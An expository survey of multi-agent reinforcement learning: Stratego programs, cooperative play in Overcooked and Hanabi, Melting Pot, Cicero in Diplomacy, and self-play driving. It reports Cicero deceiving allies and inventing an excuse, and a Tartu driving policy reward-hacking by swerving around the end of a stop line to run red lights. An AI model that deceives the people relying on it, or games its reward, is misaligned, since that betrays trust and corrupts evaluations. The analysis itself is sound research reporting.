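With three players, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them a dollar. If all three match, nobody pays. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then breaks even on average. But if two players always choose heads and the third keeps choosing at random, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses a dollar a game on average. An equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing policy alone. It doesn't protect a player when both of the others change, even if they aren't conspiring.

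In this game, everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails. A player who follows the tails equilibrium while everyone else follows the heads equilibrium loses two dollars every time. In two-player zero-sum games, any equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent, but this guarantee doesn't apply to road traffic, which has many players and isn't zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues similarly note that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game such as driving.

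### DeepNash and regularized learning

DeepMind tried to reach an equilibrium by self-play in Stratego, a board game with far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, including a flag, on a 10 × 10 board. Players can see where enemy pieces are but not their ranks. When two pieces meet, both are revealed and the weaker one is removed. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Good players bluff, and they have to vary their play so that opponents can't predict it.

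Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepMind's program, DeepNash. Its learning method stops self-play from going round in circles by pulling each policy towards a reference policy. It repeats three steps:

1. Change the reward, so that a player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does and gains when the opponent does the same. For an action with probability π under the current policy and π_ref under the reference, the penalty is η log(π/π_ref), where η sets the strength of the pull.
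2. Train by self-play on the changed game until the policies settle. The penalty guarantees that they do in the exact version of the method.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference and start again.

The paper illustrates this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins match, and the other player wins a point if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. In this example, both start by choosing heads 99.9% of the time, with η = 0.2. The first row below comes from the paper, and the others follow from applying the same rule again.

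| | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% | 0.63 |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |

Without the pull, the matcher would keep switching to the opponent's latest choice and the opponent would keep switching away. The pull makes each round settle at a compromise, and the successive compromises approach the equilibrium.

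For Stratego, a neural network replaces the exact calculation, so the proof no longer guarantees the result. DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games against itself, without search or human examples. The trained network still gave small probabilities to terrible moves. A player with a 0.1% chance of a fatal blunder on each move will make at least one in 39% of games in which it makes 500 moves. Perolat and colleagues noticed that an opponent could exploit this by making harmless moves until DeepNash blundered. They trained the network further to remove the terrible moves, and in matches DeepNash dropped nearly all moves with a probability below 3%.

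Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked with the team, found that DeepNash still sometimes made obvious mistakes, so the engineers added another fixed rule to block them. The rule seemed to prevent errors against people, but it made no significant difference when DeepNash played a copy of itself, so self-play results alone would have given the engineers no reason to add it.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games against people on the Gravon website and ranked third there. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. Some of its few losses were to a program that gambles by attacking early with a strong piece. Perolat and colleagues point out that even an exact equilibrium policy might lose some of those games.

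Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the Gravon result was less impressive than it looked. Most strong players had left the site by then, and its final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses or repeat a trick that worked. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, but most of the top-ranked players who faced it won.

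### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000 in computing. They estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at similar prices. Ataraxos also learns by self-play with a pull towards a reference policy, but its reference policy stays fixed. That policy picks a movable piece at random, then picks one of that piece's legal moves at random. The pull starts strong and weakens during training, and the policy updates shrink with it. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the policy improved fast but became too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit.

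Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before it moves. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples possible arrangements from these predictions, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, and averages the estimated results. It then adjusts its policy slightly towards the moves that did well. Searching raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the limit that kept the adjusted policy close to the original, the rating fell to 1,733, much worse than without search, because the search had become too specialized in beating the program's own style of play.

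In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in Stratego's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew he was playing a program that would not adapt to him. The games took place over three weeks so that he could prepare, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. AlphaStar's ladder opponents had none of these advantages. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

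The researchers also built a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Niemeijer first played 50 games against that version without search and lost narrowly, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way, and did worse despite his practice, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws. He evidently found no trick that won reliably, though he may still have learned something, since the second version was stronger.

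### Exploitability in the full game

The published matches for DeepNash and Ataraxos don't measure how exploitable either program is in full Stratego. Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as an approximate equilibrium but give no exploitability figure, and they say estimating the best reply to a policy is computationally intractable in a game this large. The evidence for Ataraxos is its results against people and other programs.

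Rudolph and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly in five smaller games with hidden information, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Across 7,000 training runs, the algorithm behind DeepNash usually produced more exploitable policies than PPO and two similar methods, although it came close in some games. Four of the researchers also worked on Ataraxos, which uses a related method, so they weren't neutral, but the team published its code and all its runs. They warn that other settings or longer training could change the ranking. Their results suggest that a method designed to approach equilibrium in theory may not get closest in practice.

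An adversarial policy could still provide a partial test on full Stratego. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, but the code for Ataraxos is public. Until someone tries a serious attack, Niemeijer's 20 games are encouraging but limited evidence. People had used KataGo for years before an algorithm found the ring attack, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited that weakness earlier.

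### When nobody is attacking

Most machines outside games don't face opponents who spend thousands of chip-days looking for their weaknesses, so an attacker's win rate doesn't measure how often a machine fails in ordinary use. The 97.3% figure is the chance that KataGo loses when its opponent steers towards a ring. To estimate how often it would lose this way in normal games, we'd also need to know how often such positions arise by accident. KataGo's long public record suggests that this is very rare.

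Gleave and colleagues found something similar with robots. Besides adversaries, they tested opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These opponents were also unlike anything in training, but they won less than 1% of games in sumo and the running contest. They won up to half of the games in the penalty contest, so unusual behavior can cause failures even when it isn't adversarial. In most of these games, though, an opponent had to be unusual in a particular way to cause failure.

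Still, an attack can find a real fault that ordinary testing misses, and a rare fault matters more when more people use the system. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 car trips and the policy fails in 97% of such cases. A tester who makes 1,000 trips will probably never see a failure, but a fleet that makes a million trips a day will have about ten a day. Gleave and colleagues recommend adversarial policies partly because they can uncover unexpected failures, even where no attacker exists. Other methods search for difficult situations instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which needs no training and can work with any type of agent.

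People can also exploit a machine without meaning any harm. If a self-driving car always gives way when someone steps forward, pedestrians will learn to step forward. Engineers usually test a safety-critical policy and then freeze it, as Gleave and colleagues note, so any way people find to exploit it will keep working.

The Go results also raise doubts about two common safeguards, even where there is no attacker. One is to have a system hand over control when its confidence drops, but KataGo was over 99% confident until it was too late. The other is to add a backup system. The ring attack worked on programs from several developers and on two types of network, so a backup trained in a similar way could easily fail in the same situation.

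## Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy: playing with unfamiliar partners

KataGo and Ataraxos only have to beat their opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only help a player who expected perfect play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that when two players share a reward, a partner's mistake can hurt a player who expected perfect play. In their example, an agent expects its partner to play optimally, so it picks a branch of the game that would then be worth 8 points. The partner plays differently, and they both get 1, the worst possible result.

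### Private conventions

Suppose one player can see whether her partner's card is safe to play, which it is half the time, but may only say "red" or "blue". The partner then plays the card or discards it, and both score 1 if that was the right choice. Either color can mean "play", as long as they agree:

| | Partner: red means play | Partner: blue means play |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker: red means play** | 1 | 0 |
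| **Speaker: blue means play** | 0 | 1 |

Early in self-play, a policy might happen to follow the red convention 51% of the time. When its partner is a copy of itself, following red scores 0.51 on average and following blue scores 0.49. Training therefore makes red more common, which raises the average score for following red, until the policy always follows it and scores a perfect 1. A second run that started at 49% ends up with the blue convention and also scores 1. If these two agents are paired, they get every card wrong, which is worse than guessing. Their self-play scores don't reveal this problem, because a copy always follows the same convention.

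Agents trained separately can learn different meanings for the same hint in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. According to *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, one agent used a hint about a particular color to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

### The first Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to see how much this matters with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns them 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems:

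| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | Both have to go round the same way, or they collide |
| Forced Coordination | Neither can make and deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round |

The researchers trained one agent by self-play, another in a small population of agents that learned together, and a third with a model of human play. To build the model, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network on half of them to predict what a person would do next. This network served as the third agent's training partner. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for people in simulated tests.

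The self-play agent did very well when paired with itself, but with the simulated person it struggled to match even a network that merely copied people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

With 60 real people, the difference was smaller. Teams with the human-model agent beat the other human-agent teams in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in two. In some cases, these teams also outscored pairs of people.

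Carroll and colleagues suspect that the self-play agent did better with real people than in simulation because people adapted to it. In Coordination Ring, it played as if its partner would go one particular way round, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Cramped Room, it kept to one route to the delivery point, which people could learn to keep clear. A team's score therefore doesn't show which partner adapted.

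The main analysis also leaves out 41 games in which people didn't cooperate, in many cases apparently because they were trying to find out what would make the agent fail. With these games included, the human-model agent's lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out makes sense for measuring teamwork, but a machine that works among the public will also meet people who don't cooperate.

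### Other-play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints about color and number to help each other build five stacks in the right order. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes end the game.

Other-play is a change to self-play that prevents some private conventions. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling the game without changing it. In Hanabi, these are the 5! = 120 ways of swapping the colors, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. If J is the expected score and φ is a random relabeling, other-play looks for the policy that maximizes

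average over φ of J(π, φ(π)).

During training, each player sees the colors shuffled differently, so a rule like "blue means play your first card" fails because the partner may see blue as green. A hint that tells the partner something true about a card still works.

In a game with ten levers, for example, two strangers score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so agents from different runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents trained by other-play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can single out. The red-and-blue game has no such option, so other-play can't do better than 0.5 there.

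For Hanabi, the researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether its own cards were playable.

| Training | Score with itself | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

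The scores in the second column are almost identical, so nobody could have found the problem from self-play results. But other-play didn't remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colors are shuffled.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, the best other-play agent and an existing self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, but 45% of the games with the other-play agent still ended in three mistakes, compared with 85% for self-play. The averages include points scored before the third mistake, but all those games would have scored zero under the stricter rule that *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses.

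The self-play agent that averaged 9.15 with people had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score gave little indication of how poorly it would play with people. A good cross-play score is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent will play well with people than a bad score is that it will play badly.

Other-play also needs someone to supply the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. They instead trained a sequence of agents, each learning to play with the one before it. These agents got competitive results without a list of symmetries, including when paired with a bot designed to play like a person. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps other-play but learns the symmetries, including some that go beyond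 swapping colors.

### Training with many partners

Another approach is to train the agent with so many kinds of partner that it has to adapt. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a method called fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play in Overcooked and saved three copies of each, from the start, middle and end of training. A new agent then learned to work with all 96. Partners from separate runs followed different conventions, and the early copies were clumsy. None of the 96 continued learning, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

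The agent did much worse without the clumsy partners in training. When Strouse and colleagues trained it only with the finished copies, deliveries fell from 10.6 soups a game to 4.7 with a simulated person, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Increasing the population from 4 agents to 32 raised deliveries with the simulated person from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

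In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent or one trained with a human model. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though their preference for it over the human-model agent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). These results don't show that human data is unnecessary, because the human model came from only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had, and half of that data went into the simulated person used for testing.

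A population can also lack an entire kind of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Partners trained to maximize the score all make onion soup, so a fictitious co-play agent never learns to help with anything else. When a person who disliked onions started a tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. More random seeds wouldn't have helped, because every partner had the same goal.

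*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to work badly with each other so that they learn different conventions. In a test with 25 people on Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, the resulting agent was a slightly better partner than an expert human.

### Unit tests for a cook

All these studies compare average scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) instead borrowed the software engineering practice of writing small tests for rare situations. They had first tried testing with people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples. An adversarial policy was not useful either, because a hostile partner in Overcooked can just stand in front of the delivery point.

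They wrote tests for ten kinds of situation in which the right action is obvious. For example, someone has left a finished soup on the counter, and the agent should deliver it. In other tests the agent is blocking its partner's path and should move, or the partner has stopped playing and the agent should take over. They tested each situation from several starting positions, because a trained agent may pass from one square and fail from the next.

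None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchen states and 95% on most of those with unusual partners, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard.

The researchers also tried starting training games from positions recorded in human play, which improved results on nearly every type of test. But the agents' average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell, depending on which partners they had trained with. Someone choosing agents by average reward would therefore have had no reason to prefer the more robust ones, and would sometimes have rejected them.

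These scores, like the attackers' win rates against KataGo, don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Knott and colleagues picked awkward situations and didn't estimate how often they occur. They warn that an agent could pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody had thought of.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

In most of this research, the agent plays with an unfamiliar partner in a kitchen it has already learned. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues confirmed this in 2025. A self-play agent trained in many computer-generated kitchens coordinated better with people. But when Jha and colleagues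 added varied partners, standard networks did not perform well.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two. They trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens, saved copies at different stages, and then trained a new agent with all of them in a wide range of kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered its cross-play scores.

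Seventy-three people each played with six types of agent, including the new one, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five had trained in both. People also found it less frustrating and more adaptable.

The rival methods that train in a single kitchen, including fictitious co-play and the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, failed in 100 kitchens they hadn't seen, even with partners trained the same way. Self-play across many kitchens avoided that problem but still produced private conventions. In a simpler task, where two agents had to go to the same goal, this kind of self-play scored about half as much as the new method when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar.

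Plain self-play is therefore still a poor way to train an agent for real partners, and training with varied partners in one kitchen isn't enough if the agent will work elsewhere. The new method is the best of those tested, but the tests with people covered only two small kitchens and one short game per agent. Zhang and colleagues report average scores, but not how often a team got stuck.

### Melting Pot and mixed motives

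In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players want the same thing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests that also covers rivalry and mixed motives. Its introductory example is a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

Melting Pot has 21 small game worlds and about 85 test scenarios. Researchers train a group of agents in one world, then mix them with bots they did not train with. In some scenarios the trained agents are the majority, and in others they are the minority and have to adapt to the bots' conventions. A third type fills every player slot with copies of one agent, to test what happens when everyone behaves the same way. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, usually scaled so that random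 play gets 0 and an agent trained directly on that scenario gets 1.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards among the agents during training. High training scores often came with low scores in tests with unfamiliar agents. One example was a stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, while hunting hares is safe. Two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well as their selfish versions in training, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so bots that didn't cooperate could exploit them.

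Selfish training wasn't always better. In Clean Up, players earn reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance. In a game about chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well in training by dividing up the work, but did badly when copies of the same specialist filled every place. No algorithm learned either of the two cooking games.

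Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar players, but *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) says the agents should already know the physical environment they are tested in. The unfamiliar players are also programs, so a good score is only indirect evidence of how well an agent would do with people.

### Cicero

Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy with people, a game in which players both cooperate and compete. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. An equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee a good result with seven players, and self-play can settle on conventions that human players don't share.

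The main account is *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues published in *Science* in 2022. Cicero's planning method starts from a network that imitates human players. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected score, the planner chooses it with probability proportional to

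τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose that in some position people attack 10% of the time and hold otherwise, but attacking has an expected score of 0.3 and holding only 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the planner attacks 23% of the time. With λ = 0.02, it attacks 94% of the time. Raising λ keeps play closer to human habits and gives less weight to the expected score. This resembles DeepNash's pull towards a reference policy, except that the reference here is human behavior. Cicero used the same calculation to predict what the other players would do.

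Cicero negotiated using a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. Before writing to another player, the model received Cicero's planned moves and the moves Cicero predicted or sought from that player. Other programs then filtered out messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, against 82 different people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the other players and 14.3% for an equal share among seven. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. No in-game message suggested that anyone had realized it was a program. Like AlphaStar's ladder matches, the games fairly tested the program against unsuspecting strangers but didn't measure how exploitable it was.

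Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest, because its messages had to match its plans. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023). They report that in one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend that area, and afterwards told Germany that England had been fooled. In another game, Cicero explained a technical outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

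The two sides are partly talking about different things. Tying a message to the current plan can stop some lies, but it doesn't stop Cicero from changing the plan afterwards, and an ally who relied on the promise loses in both cases. The North Sea case is harder to excuse as a change of plan, because the agreement with Germany came first. It shows that the safeguard didn't reliably keep Cicero honest, though a few selected examples can't show how often it failed.

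*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) also casts some doubt on how much negotiation contributed to Cicero's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was worse than they were at persuading and deceiving. The researchers concluded that it won mainly through strategy, so its league record is better evidence of skill at choosing moves than at cooperating.

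## Driving: from simulated self-play to real streets

Drivers rely on strangers to follow the same conventions about who goes first, but self-play could easily produce private conventions, as it did in Overcooked and Hanabi. A team at Apple nevertheless trained a driving policy by self-play alone, without any recordings of human drivers, and it outscored the best specialized programs on three benchmarks. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) calls the system Gigaflow and reports that its cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents in Gigaflow's own simulator, a figure that depends heavily on how the team set up the test.

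### How Gigaflow trains its drivers

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics chips. Each world has up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks, and a single neural network controls them all. About three times a second, the network receives one road user's speed and position, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and speeds of the 20 nearest road users, but not where they are heading. It then chooses how sharply to change the vehicle's forward and sideways acceleration. PPO trains the network on the experience of nearly all the road users together.

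A network that met only cautious copies of itself would learn to rely on their caution, so the engineers varied the drivers. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random size for each road user, random responses to the throttle and steering, and random weights for the parts of its reward. In a collision at v meters per second, a driver loses

α + 0.1v

points, where α is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point, no more than a waypoint earns, and it costs the most careful driver 4.

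Other weights set the penalties for running a red light, drifting out of lane or braking hard. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to cope with reckless drivers it can't identify in advance. In the simulator, up to 5% of drivers are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. After training, an engineer can make the same network drive carefully by choosing the weights.

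Because training discounts later rewards, a simulated driver might gain by running a long red light, even with a high penalty for doing so. Each decision covers 0.3 seconds and the discount factor is 0.999, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3%, while a one-minute wait reduces it by 18%. The engineers therefore kept red lights in training to 10 seconds or less, and found that the trained policy also waited at longer ones.

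Most simulated driving is uneventful, and the network learns very little from it. In PPO, the advantage is the difference between an action's result and the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts a return of 2 for a car on an empty straight road and the car gets 2.01, the advantage is 0.01 and the network hardly changes. If a car brakes too late at a junction and gets 1.2 instead of 2, the advantage is −0.8 and the network learns more. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage, ignoring the sign, is less than 1% of the recent maximum. If the largest advantages are around 3, it discards steps with advantages between −0.03 and 0.03.

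This technique, called advantage filtering, removed about 80% of the data and raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. In smaller training runs, it also produced better drivers. Without it, cars failed to reach up to 5% of their destinations in time.

The full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, it cost under $8,000. The cars needed a large part of that experience to learn some skills. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the cars merged reliably.

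### Scores on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on all three benchmarks without further training. CARLA is a driving simulator with routes of 1 to 3 km and staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. The tests in nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds.

| Benchmark | Best earlier program | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
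| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 94 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, with reactive traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

All the scores are out of 100. Beating five specialized records with one policy is strong evidence that self-play can teach general driving skills. However, Gigaflow had trained on stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps, so CARLA was not new to it. The Waymax benchmark has no overall score, so the researchers devised their own formula. Recorded human drivers get at most 99.07 by that formula, which left hardly any room to measure an improvement.

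The other cars in the nuPlan and Waymax tests only partly reflect human driving, although the paper describes the results as driving among human drivers. Recordings supply these cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. The Intelligent Driver Model sets their speed, using a formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. The cars can follow and brake, but they can't hesitate, bluff or misread another driver's intentions. The benchmarks therefore test whether Gigaflow can drive on real road layouts, but they hardly test whether people would understand its driving.

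### Who caused the collisions

Gigaflow's policy had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios and 187 in Waymax's 44,097. The researchers examined each one and judged its cause.

| Cause, as judged by the researchers | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible starting position or sensor error | 9 | 78 |
| Pedestrian on a fixed path walked into the car | 4 | – |
| Another vehicle ran a traffic light | 2 | – |
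| Unavoidable behavior of a scripted car | – | 104 |
| Policy at fault and able to avoid it | 0 | 5 |

It makes sense to leave out cases where a pedestrian starts inside the car. But the researchers who decided which crashes were the policy's fault had also built the system, and nuPlan's automatic scoring counted some crashes that they excused. It gave the policy 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The researchers published videos of all the collisions, so others can check their judgments. On real roads, good drivers also avoid many crashes that would have been someone else's fault.

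Even the most favorable count implies a fairly high failure rate. The Waymax scenarios last 8 seconds each and total 98 hours, so five avoidable collisions mean one every 20 hours. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, each scenario covers less than 100 m. The total distance is therefore less than 4,410 km, with at least one avoidable collision per 880 km, more than 3,000 times the rate implied by 3 million km between incidents. The rate in ordinary driving would probably be lower, since the recordings include many merges, difficult turns and encounters with pedestrians, and the scripted cars sometimes swerve into others.

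### Three million kilometers between incidents

The larger figure comes from a separate test in which every car in Gigaflow's simulator used the trained policy. An incident meant any collision or any car leaving the road. The team changed the conditions considerably:

| | Training | Long-distance test |
|---|---|---|
| Road users per world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Collision weight α | Random, 0 to 3 | 3 for everyone |
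| Random errors in vehicle movement | Yes | No |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, some missing | CARLA's standard system |
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Nearest road users observed | 20 | Up to 40 |

The engineers also made each car appear 10 cm larger on every side in the drivers' observations, which added a safety margin. Under these conditions, a car driving at about 20 km/h averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

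Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give two human figures for comparison. Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had a crash every 24,800 km. Gigaflow's distance is 3.6 times the first figure and about 120 times the second, but the conditions differed. Human drivers share the road with drunk, distracted and impatient people, while every Gigaflow car met only copies of itself with the safest settings. The copies had also trained together, so they shared any conventions that other drivers would not know. The simulator supplied the other cars' positions and speeds directly, so the test excluded perception errors, such as a camera missing a cyclist at night.

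One difference favors the humans, because the simulator counted every contact, while many minor bumps on real roads are never reported to the police. But this can't make up for the other differences, because nobody knows how often the policy would crash among real drivers.

Faults in the simulator also affect a figure like this. Once crashes became very rare in training, the engineers found that software bugs caused most of the remaining ones. Cars were "leaving the road" through gaps in the map, some less than a millimeter wide. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed the bugs. At such low crash rates, the result depends on how well the simulator works as well as on how well the policy drives.

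The paper presents the test mainly as evidence that Gigaflow can simulate traffic for long periods without constant crashes, and it supports that claim well. The researchers say they worked entirely in simulation and mostly left out perception, which means using sensors to identify what is on the road. They write that techniques for transferring policies to reality are needed "before claims can be made" about how well self-play policies work in the physical world.

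### An attempt in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use a self-play policy to drive a real car there. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes their attempt to build a system like Gigaflow with PufferDrive, a fast open-source simulator for self-play training. They trained two networks on a detailed map of Tartu. One used Deep Sets, a design similar to Gigaflow's, and the other was a transformer.

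| | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA score, official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA score, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA score, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax collision rate | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Simulated driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Network parameters | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 6 million |

CARLA's driving score combines the share of each route completed with a penalty for infractions. The transformer completed 84% of the official test routes, but infractions removed more than half of its points. It lost more points at traffic lights and stop signs than from collisions, and it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow.

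The researchers watched 110 of the transformer's red-light violations. About 84% occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently. The training simulator penalized a car for touching a red stop line, while CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes. The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy had learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and go through on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues point out that Gigaflow seems to have used a very similar reward but ran few red lights, and they don't explain why.

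The stop-sign violations happened partly because the map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. The researchers treated both as yield signs and gave no penalty for driving past them. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car didn't need to yield to anyone. In another 24% it yielded, but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to yield and created a dangerous situation.

A further test shows that cars can avoid crashes without following the rules. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. Both cars used the trained policy, and they never crashed. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The policy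 had evidently learned some other way to decide who goes first. This works when both cars use the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

The policy's behavior at crosswalks was also inconsistent. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting to cross. When pedestrians were already walking across, it stopped for 14%, drove behind 71% and cut in front of 15%. But it learned other conventions without a specific reward for them. In 127 of 128 tests where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, the car changed lanes in time.

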